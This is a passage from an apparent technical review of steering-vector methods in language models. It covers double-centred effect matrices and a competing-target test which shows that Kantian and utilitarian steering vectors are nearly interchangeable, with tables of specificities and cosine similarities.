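Here $\bar M_{s\cdot}$ is the average effect of direction $s$ on all subscales, $\bar M_{\cdot t}$ is the average effect of all directions on subscale $t$, and $\bar M$ is the overall average. If the loneliness direction raised every answer by 0.2 more than the average direction did, every entry in its row would become zero. Such shifts can be large. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, the behaviour being scored explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the effects, and the steering direction explained 5% to 15%.

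After double-centring, Hsu and colleagues averaged the two effects that each pair of subscales had on each other and compared these averages with the correlations between the students' scores. The two sets of values correlated at 0.28, with a p-value of 0.009 when tested by shuffling the subscale labels in one matrix. Another run in the same model gave a weaker result, and the researchers describe the steering experiments as exploratory.

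The match may also be partly circular, because the 16 directions came from ridge regressions trained on the students' scores, and correlated scores can produce similar directions.

Directions computed as the difference in means between high and low questionnaire answers avoid this problem. For these directions, the correlation with the human data was only 0.14 (p = 0.216). Only nine subscales had sufficiently reliable directions, so the test covered 36 pairs instead of 120 and may have been too small to detect a correlation of 0.28.

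Double-centring does not remove a good-versus-bad axis. Suppose half the subscales are positive, like life satisfaction, and half are negative, like loneliness. If steering towards any positive subscale raises the positive answers and lowers the negative ones, every row and column already averages zero, so double-centring changes nothing. The resulting pattern would resemble the human correlations. The test also leaves out the on-target effects, so it checks whether the traits are related in the expected way but not whether each direction mainly affects its own trait.

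### Steering towards rival ethical frameworks

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, October 2026) introduced the competing-target test, which measures whether a direction affects its own target more than a rival target's direction does. The targets were Kantian deontology, in which an act's morality depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare results.

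The researchers presented moral dilemmas to three models under a neutral instruction and under instructions to apply Kantian or utilitarian ethics. They subtracted the layer 20 activations for the neutral instruction from those for each framework, which gave a Kantian vector and a utilitarian vector. They then used these vectors to steer the models on dilemmas they had not used to build them. A separate language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each framework.

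Let $Y_K(v)$ be the Kantian score when the researchers steer with $v$, and $Y_U(v)$ the utilitarian score. The specificity of the pair is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big)\Big]$$

Each bracket is a comparison within one column of a behavioural matrix. A random vector, the usual control, is weaker because it lacks what the Kantian and utilitarian vectors share, such as a request for ethical reasoning. Random vectors also lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, so an ordinary disturbance could look like support for Kant.

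Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12 (about 0.083). They used an equivalence test, in which an effect counts as negligible only if its upper confidence bound is below that margin. They also used ordinary instructions naming a framework to check that the scores could separate the two frameworks. The table combines results from 32 dilemmas.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
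|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of instructions | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Specificity of vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound for vectors | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |

The vectors therefore did not usefully separate the frameworks. Scores from a second judge, made by another developer, led to the same conclusion, although its Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34. Some of the evidence does not depend on a judge, since steering with the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 59% of cases, depending on the model and the steering strength.

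In Qwen, most of these identical answers also matched the unsteered one, so neither vector had changed the answer. The steering was fairly weak, at most half the natural length of the difference between the instructions, so Xu and Sun repeated the test at the full length and at twice that length. Only OLMo reached the margin, with a specificity of 0.14 at twice the length, but its answers got worse.

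Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone passed the same test in all three models, with specificities of 0.22 to 0.28 at twice their natural length. The test can therefore detect directions with distinct effects.

The angles help explain the difference. The cosine between the two tone vectors ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, but the cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors ranged from 0.85 to 0.90. The component shared by the two ethical vectors resembled the effect of a general instruction to apply some ethical framework, and only 5% to 8% of their squared length distinguished one framework from the other.

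Readers can also use the published cosines to check Campbell and Fiske's central comparison directly. Xu and Sun built each vector from two collections of dilemmas, with the instruction either before or after the dilemma.

| Cosine similarity | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same framework, new sample of dilemmas | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Same framework, instruction in a different place | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
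| Same framework, different collection of dilemmas | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Different frameworks, same method | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Vectors for different frameworks were more similar to each other than vectors for the same framework from different methods. The vectors are highly reliable, so random error does not explain this failure. Here the geometric matrix and the steering test lead to the same conclusion.

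Subtracting the utilitarian activations from the Kantian ones, instead of subtracting neutral ones, removed the shared request and improved steering somewhat. Steering at up to four times the natural length of this difference recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of instructions without much loss of quality.

### Combining angles with effects

A high cosine limits how much two directions' effects can differ. For two directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, Xu and Sun show that the effects of weak steering differ by at most

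$$\alpha \lVert g \rVert \sqrt{2(1 - c)}$$

where $\alpha \lVert g \rVert$ is the largest change in the score that any direction of that length could produce. The limit is 20% of this largest change at a cosine of 0.98, and 77% at a cosine of 0.70. A low cosine sets no minimum difference, so even perpendicular directions can have the same effect.

The table gives the conclusion that each combination supports. "Similar" effects are clearly above zero and differ by less than the chosen margin.

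| Cosine | Effects | Same trait, two methods | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Similar | The methods converge, but the label still needs a discriminant test | The directions do not separate the traits |
| High | Different | A small component matters for behaviour, or the steering conditions differ | The difference between the directions may be a better steering vector than either |
| Low | Similar | Either direction will steer, but they may disagree as monitors | The directions differ in activation space but do not control the traits separately |
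| Low | Different | The methods do not converge, so at least one label is doubtful or the trait has several forms | The directions are distinct in both respects, which is discriminant evidence |
| Any | None detected | Steering adds no evidence about the label | Steering adds no evidence about whether the traits are separate |

The first row is the easiest to misread. In the study of ethical frameworks, the difference in means and the first principal component had a cosine above 0.999 for each framework, and linear probes had cosines of at least 0.97 with the difference in means. A researcher who tested only the Kantian vectors would have seen three extraction methods agree almost perfectly, but would have missed that the utilitarian vectors had nearly the same effect.
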